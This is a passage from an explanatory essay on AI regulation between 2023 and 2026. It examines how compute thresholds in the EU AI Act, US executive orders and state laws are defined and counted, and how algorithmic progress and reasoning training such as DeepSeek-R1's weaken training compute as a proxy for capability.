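# How technical shifts in AI between 2023 and 2026 affected the features that rules rely on

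## What rules for AI hold on to, and how they can lose their grip

Lawmakers who write rules for advanced artificial intelligence have to decide whom and what the rules cover. They cannot observe danger directly, so they attach duties to features that an official can check, such as how much computing power went into a model, whether a company has put it on the market, or how much that company earns. A feature used this way is a rule anchor. A voting age of 18 works the same way. It stands in for maturity, which polling clerks cannot measure, and it does so tolerably well because the age at which people mature does not change suddenly.

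AI is less settled. Between 2023 and 2026, developers began to build models that work through a problem at length before answering, small models that learn from large ones, freely downloadable models close to the best in the world, and systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Each of these changes affected at least one feature that rules rely on. People who doubt that international rules for AI can work cite these changes as their main evidence. Their argument, the pacing objection, is that AI changes faster than governments can agree on and revise rules, especially international ones, so the rules fail to cover what they were meant to cover.

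### The pacing objection

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, set out half of this objection in 1980. While a technology is young and easy to control, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Companies and customers have by then adapted to the technology, and some of them will fight to keep it as it is.

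The other half concerns speed, and it became known as the "pacing problem" through a book by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. In it, Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, gathered evidence that computing power and biological knowledge had grown exponentially while legislatures, agencies and courts had become slower to react. Andrew Askland observed in the introduction that rules on information technology often address a "snapshot" of something that is already changing. Marchant's most telling example comes from air pollution law. The US Congress tied its requirements for attaining clean air to an ozone standard and made no provision for a change in that standard, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update it periodically. The problem there came from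 poor drafting rather than new technology.

Collingridge's argument is that people know too little about a technology's risks early on and that vested interests resist change later, so it would hold even if parliaments worked quickly. Marchant argues that lawmaking is too slow to keep up with technology, which could be true even if everyone knew the risks from the start. Both arguments seem to apply to AI, so the objection deserves to be stated in its strongest form.

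In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate that the computing used to train models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, cites research finding that better algorithms add the equivalent of another doubling of the computing budget every nine months. Lawmakers cannot know early on which observable feature will accompany danger, so they pick the best stand-in they have. Developers then look for cheaper ways to achieve the same ability, for ordinary commercial reasons, and their systems may no longer have the feature the rule relies on, even if nobody meant to evade the law. By the time regulators notice, an industry has grown up around the new method.

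Treaties make these problems worse, because each change of wording needs the consent of states with different interests. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only the G7 countries belonged to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while a hundred other countries belonged to none. He argues that large changes in international institutions have usually required a war or a comparable crisis first. He allows for exceptions, of which the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is the best known, but AI is changing fast and there is no consensus on the problem.

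Several writers draw strong conclusions from this. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argues in *The AI power paradox* that no earlier technology offers a workable model for governing AI. Wyckoff (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, expects loose networks of institutions to remain the only form of international cooperation able to respond to AI's pace, and advises against consolidating them. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications technology, adds that even developers are deeply uncertain about future risks and uses. Perhaps the best evidence is the first International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science backed by 30 countries and published in January 2025. Its writers soon decided that a yearly report was too slow and issued an interim update. In Transformer's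 *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, they explained that reasoning models had been a recent development of uncertain importance when the report first appeared. They only had to describe the field, so a treaty conference, which must also negotiate binding text, may find it even harder to keep up.

### Where the objection needs more than speed

Regulators of other technologies have done better than the argument would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that control often lags and then catches up. Cars and factories changed a great deal, but control could catch up because their harm still came through flows of material and energy that people already knew how to measure. As the article puts it, innovation "does not disrupt the periodic table of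 the elements". An inspector who measures sulphur at the chimney, for example, has little need to follow changes to the furnace.

The same article is much less optimistic about what it calls weakly defined technologies, including AI. A single name covers many different activities, and people can easily get past a fixed legal boundary in small steps, as researchers did with clumsy bans on cloning and stem-cell work. The useful question about AI is therefore whether it has a measurable quantity that stays connected to the harm as the engineering changes, like the sulphur measured at the chimney. Training compute has been the main candidate.

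Other sceptics doubt more generally that law lags behind technology. An anonymous expert in a European survey, *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), called regulatory lag an old argument and "not universally true", because laws such as the EU's data protection regulation and its AI Act are neutral between technologies. The AI Act is only partly neutral, because it also contains a specific number of computer operations, which ties that provision about as closely to one way of building AI as a legal provision can be. Chesterman makes a more careful argument. He writes that AI for the most part speeds up and transforms activities that existing law already covers, and that many of the gaps come from single words. For example, maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, and traffic law in many countries makes it an offence to leave a car unattended. Legislators will have to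 amend such provisions before crewless ships and driverless cars can operate, but they will not have to rethink the rest of maritime or traffic law.

Technical change, however fast, therefore makes a rule miss its target only if it affects the particular feature the rule relies on, and does so in a way that an amendment cannot fix. Whether this has happened has to be checked separately for each feature.

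### The things a rule can point at

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, a computer runs data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. Developers begin with pre-training, a long run on a large and varied set of data, and then use post-training to shape the model for particular uses. When training ends, the weights are stored as a file. Anyone who has the file can run the model and can copy the file like any other.

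Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model's weights, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. According to Heim and Koessler, one Nvidia A100, a chip that many AI developers have used, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. To reach 10^25, the figure in the EU's AI Act, a company would need roughly 53,000 of these chips running for a week, and more in practice, since chips seldom run at their rated speed. Rules on chips concern a chip's performance in operations per second, which is like a car's speed, while training compute is like the distance the car has covered.

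Inference is the use of a finished model. A computer runs a user's question through the weights to produce an answer. One answer takes very little computing compared with training, but the answers for hundreds of millions of users can together take far more than training did. An agent is a model connected to tools, a memory and a control loop so that it can carry out a task of many steps, such as finding a fault in a program, changing the code, running the tests and trying again. Its abilities depend partly on the weights and partly on the software around them. Heim and Koessler call the weights and source code the "model" and everything beyond them the "system", and they note that regulators have no common way of separating the two.

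Rules for AI rely on six main features. Training compute has the largest literature. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and it places extra duties on the model's provider. This threshold is easy to state, but it doesn't measure what the model does.

A rule also needs a unit to which it applies, usually the model. When someone alters a model, it can be unclear whether the result counts as a new one. Under SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, a covered model became a new covered model with its own duties if a developer trained it further with more than 3 × 10^25 operations. With less further training, it counted as a derivative of the original.

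Release on the market is the feature most familiar from other product law. The AI Act applies to companies that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. Rules against theft and misuse rely on control of the weights, because they assume that somebody has the file and can restrict access to it. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers of the largest models to report how they protected their weights. Export law relies on chip performance. Since October 2022, the United States has required licences to export chips above set performance limits to China. A rule can also rely on features of the developer, whatever model it is training. California's SB 53, from 2025, reserves its heaviest duties for developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million.

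Proposals for international agreements rely on the same few features. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews earlier plans and recommends a treaty that would require rigorous oversight of AI development above a compute threshold. If training compute turned out to be useless as a basis for rules, the problem would extend well beyond the EU.

### How an anchor fails

Heim and Koessler explain why rules can rely on training compute. It rises with a model's capabilities and so, roughly, with its risks. Developers can calculate it cheaply and estimate it before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it. It is hard to reduce without weakening the model, and it is proportionate to cost, which keeps small firms out of scope. Most of these reasons also apply to other features that rules rely on, and they yield a three-part test.

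An anchor can stop predicting capability or risk, so that models on either side of the line no longer differ in the way that justified drawing it. Some mismatch is normal, and Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for harm. An imperfect anchor is still useful if it sorts models well enough for a regulator to know where to look first.

An anchor can also stop being measurable by the people who need the measurement at the time they need it. Direct tests of what a model can do are better guides to risk than an operation count, as Heim and Koessler concede, but they require a finished model. This trade-off runs through the whole debate. An anchor that predicts risk well but can be measured only after the harm has occurred is of no use as a first filter.

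The feature a rule relies on can also stop identifying a person or company able to comply. If one company pre-trains a model and a dozen others retrain it for their own purposes, the first company cannot report what the others did. A duty to guard a file achieves little once the file is on thousands of private computers. In such cases, the feature may still predict risk well, and a regulator could still measure it, even though no one can carry out the duty.

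When a rule has a fault, how much must change to fix it matters as much as the fault itself. Suppose a country passes a one-sentence law requiring any company that trains a model with more than 100 units of computing to have it tested before selling it. When the law passes, models above 100 units can do something dangerous and models below cannot.

Eighteen months later, better algorithms have cut the computing needed for the same ability to a quarter. Models now become dangerous at 25 units, but the law still requires tests only from 100, so a company that trains a dangerous model with 40 doesn't have to test it. More computing still means more danger, so parliament can fix this problem, called drift, by lowering the threshold from 100 to 25.

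Then a company trains a model with 20 units, stops, and uses another 15 in a further round that it records as "adjustment". Changing the number again would not help, because the dispute is about what to count. Parliament has to rewrite the definition of training to include later rounds, and decide who adds up the units when a second company does the adjusting. The law then counts all 35 units and works as before.

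Finally, a method spreads that makes some two-unit models as dangerous as 25-unit models, while most two-unit models are still harmless ones that students train by the thousand. A threshold of 25 units now misses the dangerous two-unit models, while a threshold of two would make testers examine thousands of harmless student models. No threshold in between works better, and redefining training doesn't help, because everyone agrees on how much computing each model took. Computing no longer works as the law's anchor, so lawmakers have to find another.

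The full pacing objection holds only if that last outcome occurs. Drift and bad definitions can be fixed by routine updates, though these may come too late. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every nine months and an international body takes three years to change a threshold, the old threshold will be sixteen times too high by the time it is replaced. People can also disagree about whether to raise or lower a threshold. Heim and Koessler see more efficient algorithms as a reason to lower a compute threshold, but they would raise it if the models above it turned out to be harmless, or if falling costs brought too many small developers within its scope.

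How well a rule copes with drift depends a good deal on who may change the number and how fast. Marchant's remedies include quicker rule-making, compulsory periodic reviews and sunset clauses, under which a rule lapses unless the legislature renews it. In the same volume, Lyn Gaudet and Marchant caution that legislatures often renew such rules without re-examining them. For treaties, Kenneth Abbott proposes a framework convention with standing institutions beneath it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, partly follows this approach. It leaves many details to annexes, and its commentary presents the numerical thresholds as best guesses that need further study. These measures help little when an anchor has stopped working, because even a committee that can revise a number every month still needs a suitable quantity to measure.

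### Why repeal proves little

Some of the rules that appear in these debates are no longer in force, or never were. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on entering office in 2025, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047. Both used compute thresholds, but neither outcome is evidence that advances in AI made those thresholds fail. A president can revoke an order even if its threshold separates models perfectly, and SB 1047 never became law, so its threshold was never applied to a model.

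*Social Control of Technological Risks* distinguishes knowing what to control from having the political and legal means to control it. Even where the science of a pollutant was well understood, the article notes, people who wanted limits often lost the first one or two political contests to the industries concerned. AI companies also resist limits. They increasingly accept regulation in theory, Chesterman observes, but oppose any specific proposal in practice. A rule defeated by such opposition has failed politically, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes for a treaty, but its defeat doesn't show whether the feature it relied on tracked what it was meant to track.

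The same goes for a rule that remains law but is not enforced. If no authority has ever asked a developer for its operation count, nobody has learned whether the developer could have supplied one. A rule's survival is weak evidence too, since a legislature may keep a useless threshold for years simply because no one has removed it. A government may repeal a rule because its anchor has stopped working, but then the evidence is whatever persuaded the government, such as a set of small models that matched the large ones. That evidence would count just as much if the rule were still in force.

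## How training compute became the main threshold

Lawmakers settled on training compute largely because AI developers already relied on it. During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and a number called loss measures how wrong its predictions are. Researchers who trained many models of different sizes found that loss falls fairly smoothly as training compute increases, as long as the model and its training text grow together. Companies can use these patterns, called scaling laws, to estimate the gain from a larger training run before paying for it.

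Legislators care more about what a model can do than about its loss, and abilities improve less smoothly than loss does. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, could barely add or multiply until accuracy rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Critics reply that such jumps appear because answers are marked only right or wrong, and that a finer measure would show steady progress. But whether the result is right or wrong is often what matters, as with whether a self-driving car crashes. If abilities do arrive in jumps, a regulator can't use an operation count to predict which one comes next. The count can still identify models larger than any before, where surprises are most likely, and Heim and Koessler think those models are the most important ones for a threshold to catch.

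Other possible thresholds were harder to use. Nobody knows how many users a model will have until after its release, and developers can change the number of parameters without changing ability much. A company can stay under a limit on test scores by building a model that does badly on the test and well at everything else, but it can't cut compute without weakening the model. It also knows its compute in advance, because a large run can use tens of thousands of chips for months and has to be planned.

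Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million. These estimates include only chip rental for the final training run and assume an optimistic rental price. Such costs keep most universities and small firms below both thresholds, but less so each year, because the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled roughly every 2.1 years.

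In principle, outsiders can check a model's training compute more easily than its abilities. Cloud companies hold data on how customers use their chips, according to *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service. A regulator could test a developer's declared compute against that data without seeing the model's design. It could also investigate models that perform suspiciously well for their declared compute. But Erben and colleagues find it unclear whether the AI Act lets anyone demand this data, so in Europe the advantage is still mostly potential.

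### Working out the number

For most language models, two figures are enough for a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

C is the training compute in FLOP. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces, often words or parts of words, that developers split the training text into. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. It then works back through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

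Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the EU's threshold. Erben and colleagues compare this with a fuller calculation that includes the extra operations needed to process long texts. The fuller calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 per cent.

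The formula is harder to apply to DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters, but most belong to small sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of these. About 37 billion parameters are therefore active for any one token. Only these count in the formula, because the chips perform no calculations with the idle ones. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the EU's threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters would wrongly give about 6 × 10^25, far above the threshold.

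A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. If the chips ran at half their top speed of 300 trillion operations a second, the total is about 10^23 operations. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is small next to the factor of ten between the main legal thresholds.

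### The thresholds as enacted

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Tell the government about training plans, protection of the weights and results of safety tests |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP, added up over all training | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity |
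| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Publish information about the model and report serious safety incidents, with further duties for the largest companies |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 operations | Publish safety plans and report safety incidents |

Illinois lawmakers have since taken the same route with SB 315.

The tenfold gap between the US and EU thresholds reflected their different purposes. As of July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, while outside estimates already put GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra above 10^25. The executive order was aimed at the next generation of models and mainly required developers to report information, while the AI Act covered the leading models of the day and required considerably more.

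The thresholds also have different legal effects. Under the executive order, the operation count determined whether a developer had to report. Article 51 of the EU AI Act instead bases its extra duties on whether a model has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A count above 10^25 creates only a presumption that a model has them. A provider can try to rebut that presumption, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

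The biological threshold in the executive order had the weakest basis. Heim and Koessler note that researchers have not established scaling laws for specialised biological tools, whose abilities depend far more on data quality. These tools also need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to cover them also covers many laboratories.

### What the EU counts as training compute

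The AI Act uses the term "cumulative" computation without listing what to add up. A recital in its preamble mentions pre-training, the generation of synthetic data (training material generated by a model) and fine-tuning. The European Commission turned this into a general rule in its 2025 guidelines, which say that providers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, and in any case all compute that directly updates its parameters. The guidelines do not bind companies, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

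The count starts with the large pre-training run and continues for as long as the same provider develops the model, even after release. A model can therefore start below 10^25 and exceed it months later, so its provider has to keep tracking the total. If the provider generates synthetic data and keeps it private, the compute used to generate it also counts, even for data the provider discards. A company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count all 100, because it needed them all to find the 10. If a provider combines the weights of several models, it adds up the compute that went into each.

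Companies may leave out of their compute count safety testing and other diagnostic work, failed experiments, research that produced only knowledge for the staff, and the training of helper models that score another model's answers. They may also leave out the training of a larger "teacher" model whose outputs they use. Compute used to generate synthetic data doesn't count either if anyone can download the data, since nobody can reliably tell it from the rest of the public internet. On this reading, a developer could lower its count by publishing its synthetic data, though its competitors could then use the data too.

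The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 per cent, so a company could in good faith report 8 × 10^24 operations for a run that took slightly more than 10^25. The company must estimate the total before pre-training begins and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold, so it may have to give notice before the model exists.

Heim and Koessler had advised counting only pre-training compute, because the scaling laws describe pre-training and because companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so the total would have to be recalculated each time. Fine-tuning also added little, usually about 1 per cent of the compute used for pre-training, and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. Heim later co-wrote the 2025 study for the Commission, which recommends counting every operation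 that directly updates the parameters unless there is a clear reason to exclude it. The study says that its recommendation would probably have been different a year earlier, because developers had since begun to use more compute in the later stages of training. The drafters of the AI Act had included those stages from the start. Their broad wording was harder to apply, but it didn't have to be amended when practice changed.

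### Drift in both directions

Even with a settled definition, a fixed threshold gradually becomes outdated. Legislators expected this, so Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, for reasons such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

The estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every nine months is one of several. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated a halving time of about eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly five to 14. This range matters greatly for setting a threshold. With a halving time of 14 months, developers could match a model trained with 10^25 operations after three years using about 1.7 × 10^24. With a halving time of five months, they would need only about 7 × 10^22, which is less than the amount the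 Commission considers typical for a model with one billion parameters.

Erben and colleagues explain that better figures are hard to get because measuring the effect of one improvement at the frontier means repeating enormous training runs with and without it, which is prohibitively expensive. They cite DeepSeek's models as the latest example of the trend. By DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks, and by the formula above it did so with about a twelfth of the compute. One pair of models from two companies is weak evidence for a general rate, but it shows how much training compute can differ between models of similar ability.

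Meanwhile, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of charts from a research institute that tracks AI models, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models grows fivefold each year. Developers have mostly used more efficient algorithms to train more powerful models, not to save money. So a fixed compute threshold misses more and more small models that can do what large ones once did, while also covering more and more large models, many of which are no longer near the frontier.

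It is uncertain how many models will pass these thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028 between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP, with a median of 165, and between 45 and 148 will have passed 10^26, with a median of 81. Both ranges are 90 per cent confidence intervals. Epoch AI counts only notable models that had a new training run of their own. In its data, xAI's Grok-3 was the first to pass 10^26, in February 2025, and Epoch projects that about 30 models will have done so by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Erben and colleagues predicted how many models would exceed 10^25 at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Their intervals ran from a low of 25 to a high of 2,007, a range so wide that it is little help to an agency that has to hire evaluators.

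A relative threshold would keep the number of covered models much steadier than a fixed one. Kumar and Manning also considered setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that this would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Erben and colleagues, who want regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, warn that companies could not be sure in advance which rules would apply to them, and that a leading laboratory could shift the threshold for everyone by choosing when to disclose a large run. For now, they recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year.

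Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A law meant to catch every model that can help with a cyberattack has to lower its threshold as algorithms make smaller models more capable, while a law meant to catch the leading models, regardless of their capabilities, has to raise it as compute budgets grow. With compute growing fivefold a year, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run has to rise tenfold about every 17 months to keep pace. The AI Act is closer to the kind of law that targets leading models, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission confirms in its guidelines that this level isn't fixed. However, the Act's compute threshold stays the same until someone changes it.

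### The dispute over compute and risk

Sara Hooker, then head of the research group Cohere For AI, doubted in 2024 that any compute threshold would be adequate. Her essay *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* is the main source for Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer for policymakers. Cohere builds language models, so it has an interest in how governments regulate them, but its argument deserves a response on its merits.

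Cohere argues that thresholds work in medicine and aviation because what they measure bears directly on the harm. A low birth weight, for example, is itself a danger to the child. Training compute is supposed to indicate ability, and ability to indicate risk, but Cohere thinks both steps are weak. Ability also depends on data quality, fine-tuning, access to tools and model design, and performance on some tasks has fallen as compute rose. Risk depends on what is in the training data and where people use the model. A developer could keep its model just under the threshold and ignore the dangers, while regulators spent their time on harmless models above it.

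Cohere's most striking evidence is that small models often beat large ones. Llama-3 8B, for instance, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two models differ less in training compute than in size. Falcon was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on about 15 trillion, so by the formula Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24 operations and Llama 7 × 10^23, or about a fifth as many. That is still a large difference for models released within eight months of each other, and it supports Hooker's view that data and technique matter a great deal. However, both models were well below every general threshold in force, so comparing them is little help in judging whether 10^25 or 10^26 was the right place to set one.

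Heim and Koessler accept most of Hooker's premises, including that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but they disagree with Hooker about what a threshold is supposed to do. If crossing it only obliges a company to notify the government and test its model, a false alarm leads to some paperwork and testing, and the test results can then be used to decide which safeguards the model needs. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society. User numbers are also a crude guide to harm, but they help the regulator decide which platforms to examine. In their view, Hooker's essay lacks nuance about this function and misdescribes the regulations that use it.

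This defence only partly fits the AI Act, which also requires providers to reduce systemic risks and secure their models. A company that contests its classification must comply while the Commission considers the case, and the Commission will not accept added safeguards as grounds for exempting a model. Heim and Koessler hoped that codes of practice would adjust these duties according to test results, so that they would not depend on the operation count alone.

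False alarms also matter less than misses in a first filter. A harmless model above the threshold goes through some unnecessary tests, but a dangerous one below it may never be tested unless the regulator hears of it some other way. The case for using compute as a first filter therefore depends on few dangerous models falling below the threshold. Heim and Koessler had reasons to expect this. They thought it unlikely that post-training would let a model skip several generations, and they expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. They also cited estimates that improvements after pre-training can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, and suggested that regulators set thresholds about ten times lower to allow for future gains, though that margin would not cover the upper end of the estimates. Hooker warned that thresholds might soon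 be obsolete. In September 2024, within months of both papers, OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

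## Reasoning training: large gains from little added training compute

OpenAI published little about how it had trained o1. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar scores in mathematics, and described its training in detail. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also describes an experimental version called R1-Zero. DeepSeek made it by applying only reinforcement learning to a model it had already pre-trained, so R1-Zero is an unusually clear example of what this method can do. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely.

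### How trial and error produces a reasoning model

DeepSeek started from the pre-trained version of DeepSeek-V3, before any fine-tuning. It collected questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a definite answer and programming tasks with tests. In a short instruction, it told the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer, but gave no advice on how to reason.

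The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, which differed because a language model picks each token partly at random. A program then scored each attempt, giving credit for a correct final answer and for setting out the reasoning and answer in the required format. The quality of the reasoning did not affect the score.

The program then compared each attempt with the others on the same question:

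advantage = (score of the attempt − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores vary. Suppose that a correct attempt scores one, a wrong one scores zero, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The computer adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is about 3.9, so a correct attempt has more influence when successes are rare. Limits on each adjustment keep the model from changing too much at once.

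DeepSeek ran 10,400 rounds of 32 questions each, with about 16 attempts at each question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. As training went on, the attempts grew longer, and the model began to check its work and try other approaches. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek had not given it examples of this during the reinforcement learning. Presumably the habits spread because attempts that contained them were more often correct.

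On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, the share of problems R1-Zero solved in a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The contest took place before DeepSeek finished collecting its pre-training data, and the company concedes that its filters could have missed reworded test problems. However, R1-Zero also scored 88.1 per cent on a Chinese mathematics olympiad held after data collection ended, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the AIME result.

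### What the extra training cost

DeepSeek used about 101,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s to turn the base model into R1-Zero. Pre-training had taken 2,664,000 hours on the same type of chip, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), so the reasoning training added about 4 per cent. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour, this added training cost $202,000. These are the company's own figures and exclude earlier experiments, including trials on a smaller model.

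An outside estimate was much higher. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* puts the reinforcement learning for R1 at about 6 × 10^23 operations, or 20 per cent of pre-training, assuming that the model generated about 2 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's published settings suggest that this is too high. They limit the length of each attempt, so R1-Zero can have generated at most about 210 billion tokens, and R1 took fewer chip-hours than R1-Zero. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes another six. The maximum of 210 billion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10^22 operations, or 2 per cent of pre-training, plus some extra computation for processing long texts.

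MiniMax, another Chinese company, spent more on the same stage, though still a modest sum. A table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists about 258,000 H800 hours for the reinforcement learning of MiniMax's M1 model, at a cost of $530,000.

### How much pre-training the gain was worth

OpenAI's models allow a similar comparison, though with weaker data. In an article written with staff of Google DeepMind, Epoch AI compares GPT-4o, a conventional model, with o1-high, which is o1 set to reason at length. The score rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on the hardest problems in a collection of school mathematics. Epoch thinks the reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. But OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built from GPT-4o or said how much compute it used,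 and Epoch calls its assumptions on both points best guesses.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* expresses such gains as the increase in pre-training compute that GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It fits a curve relating the scores of OpenAI's conventional models to their pre-training compute, then uses the curve to find the compute that corresponds to o1's score. For o1-high on GPQA Diamond, the result is about nine times GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Across several models and tests, the estimates range from no gain to a hundredfold, with about tenfold in the middle.

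Part of the gain came not from training but from reasoning models writing much longer answers, which takes more computing each time someone uses them. Epoch estimates that training and longer thinking contributed about equally, based on versions of Anthropic's Claude that can run with or without extended thinking. The method also depends on a handful of models from each company and ignores other improvements made in the same period.

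The gains varied by task. About a tenth of the tests that Epoch examined showed practically no improvement, including a test of identifying where a photograph was taken. Reasoning models also gained little on a test of creative writing. DeepSeek's R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the AIME problems, against 39.2 per cent for the finished version of V3, but on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, it scored only 49.2 per cent against V3's 42.0 per cent. Guo and colleagues explain that they had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks because software tests take a long time to run.

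### A sound count with a changing meaning

None of this makes training compute harder to count in principle, and the EU and California already include reinforcement learning in their totals. The main gap is that the European Commission lets developers exclude the compute used to train a second model that scores the first one's answers. Developers often train such a model for tasks that a simple program can't score, such as writing.

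However, reasoning training has changed how much capability a given operation count indicates. Adding Epoch's high estimate for the reasoning stage to the 3.3 × 10^24 operations of V3's pre-training gives 3.9 × 10^24 for R1, still well below the EU's threshold. Using DeepSeek's figures, the total is barely above V3's. Yet R1 roughly matched o1 on the AIME and came within about four points of it on GPQA Diamond. V3 was already below the threshold, so reasoning training did not create the gap in coverage, but it made the model much more capable in some subjects while adding little to its operation count.

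One possible remedy is to write a law that gives operations in reasoning training more weight, but no single weight would be right for long. If less than a tenth more compute raised GPQA Diamond scores as much as nine times the pre-training would have, each of those operations was worth at least 80 pre-training operations on that test, partly because the answers were longer. On the photograph test, the same operations were worth almost nothing. The weight would also have to fall as developers did more reasoning training, because each further operation would add less.

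Lowering the threshold is simpler. Epoch AI's central estimate for the gain from reasoning training would just use up the tenfold margin that Heim and Koessler suggested. If all leading developers adopt the method to a similar extent, their models still rank roughly by total compute, and a lower threshold restores most of what the rule has lost. Epoch AI doubts that this would be enough, because nobody understands well how reasoning training combines with other new methods. This concern matters most while some developers use a method heavily and others don't, since two models with the same total compute can then differ in capability as much as if one had ten times the pre-training compute. A lower threshold also covers many older models that never had reasoning training.

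Reasoning training also affects efforts to detect under-reported compute by looking for models that perform too well for the compute declared. In 2024, a reasoning model with honestly declared compute would have looked just like a conventional model with under-reported compute, so anyone using this check now has to compare reasoning models with each other.

### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5

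OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. It had usually increased training compute about a hundredfold from one numbered generation to the next, and the publication Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pre-training to continue the pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding.

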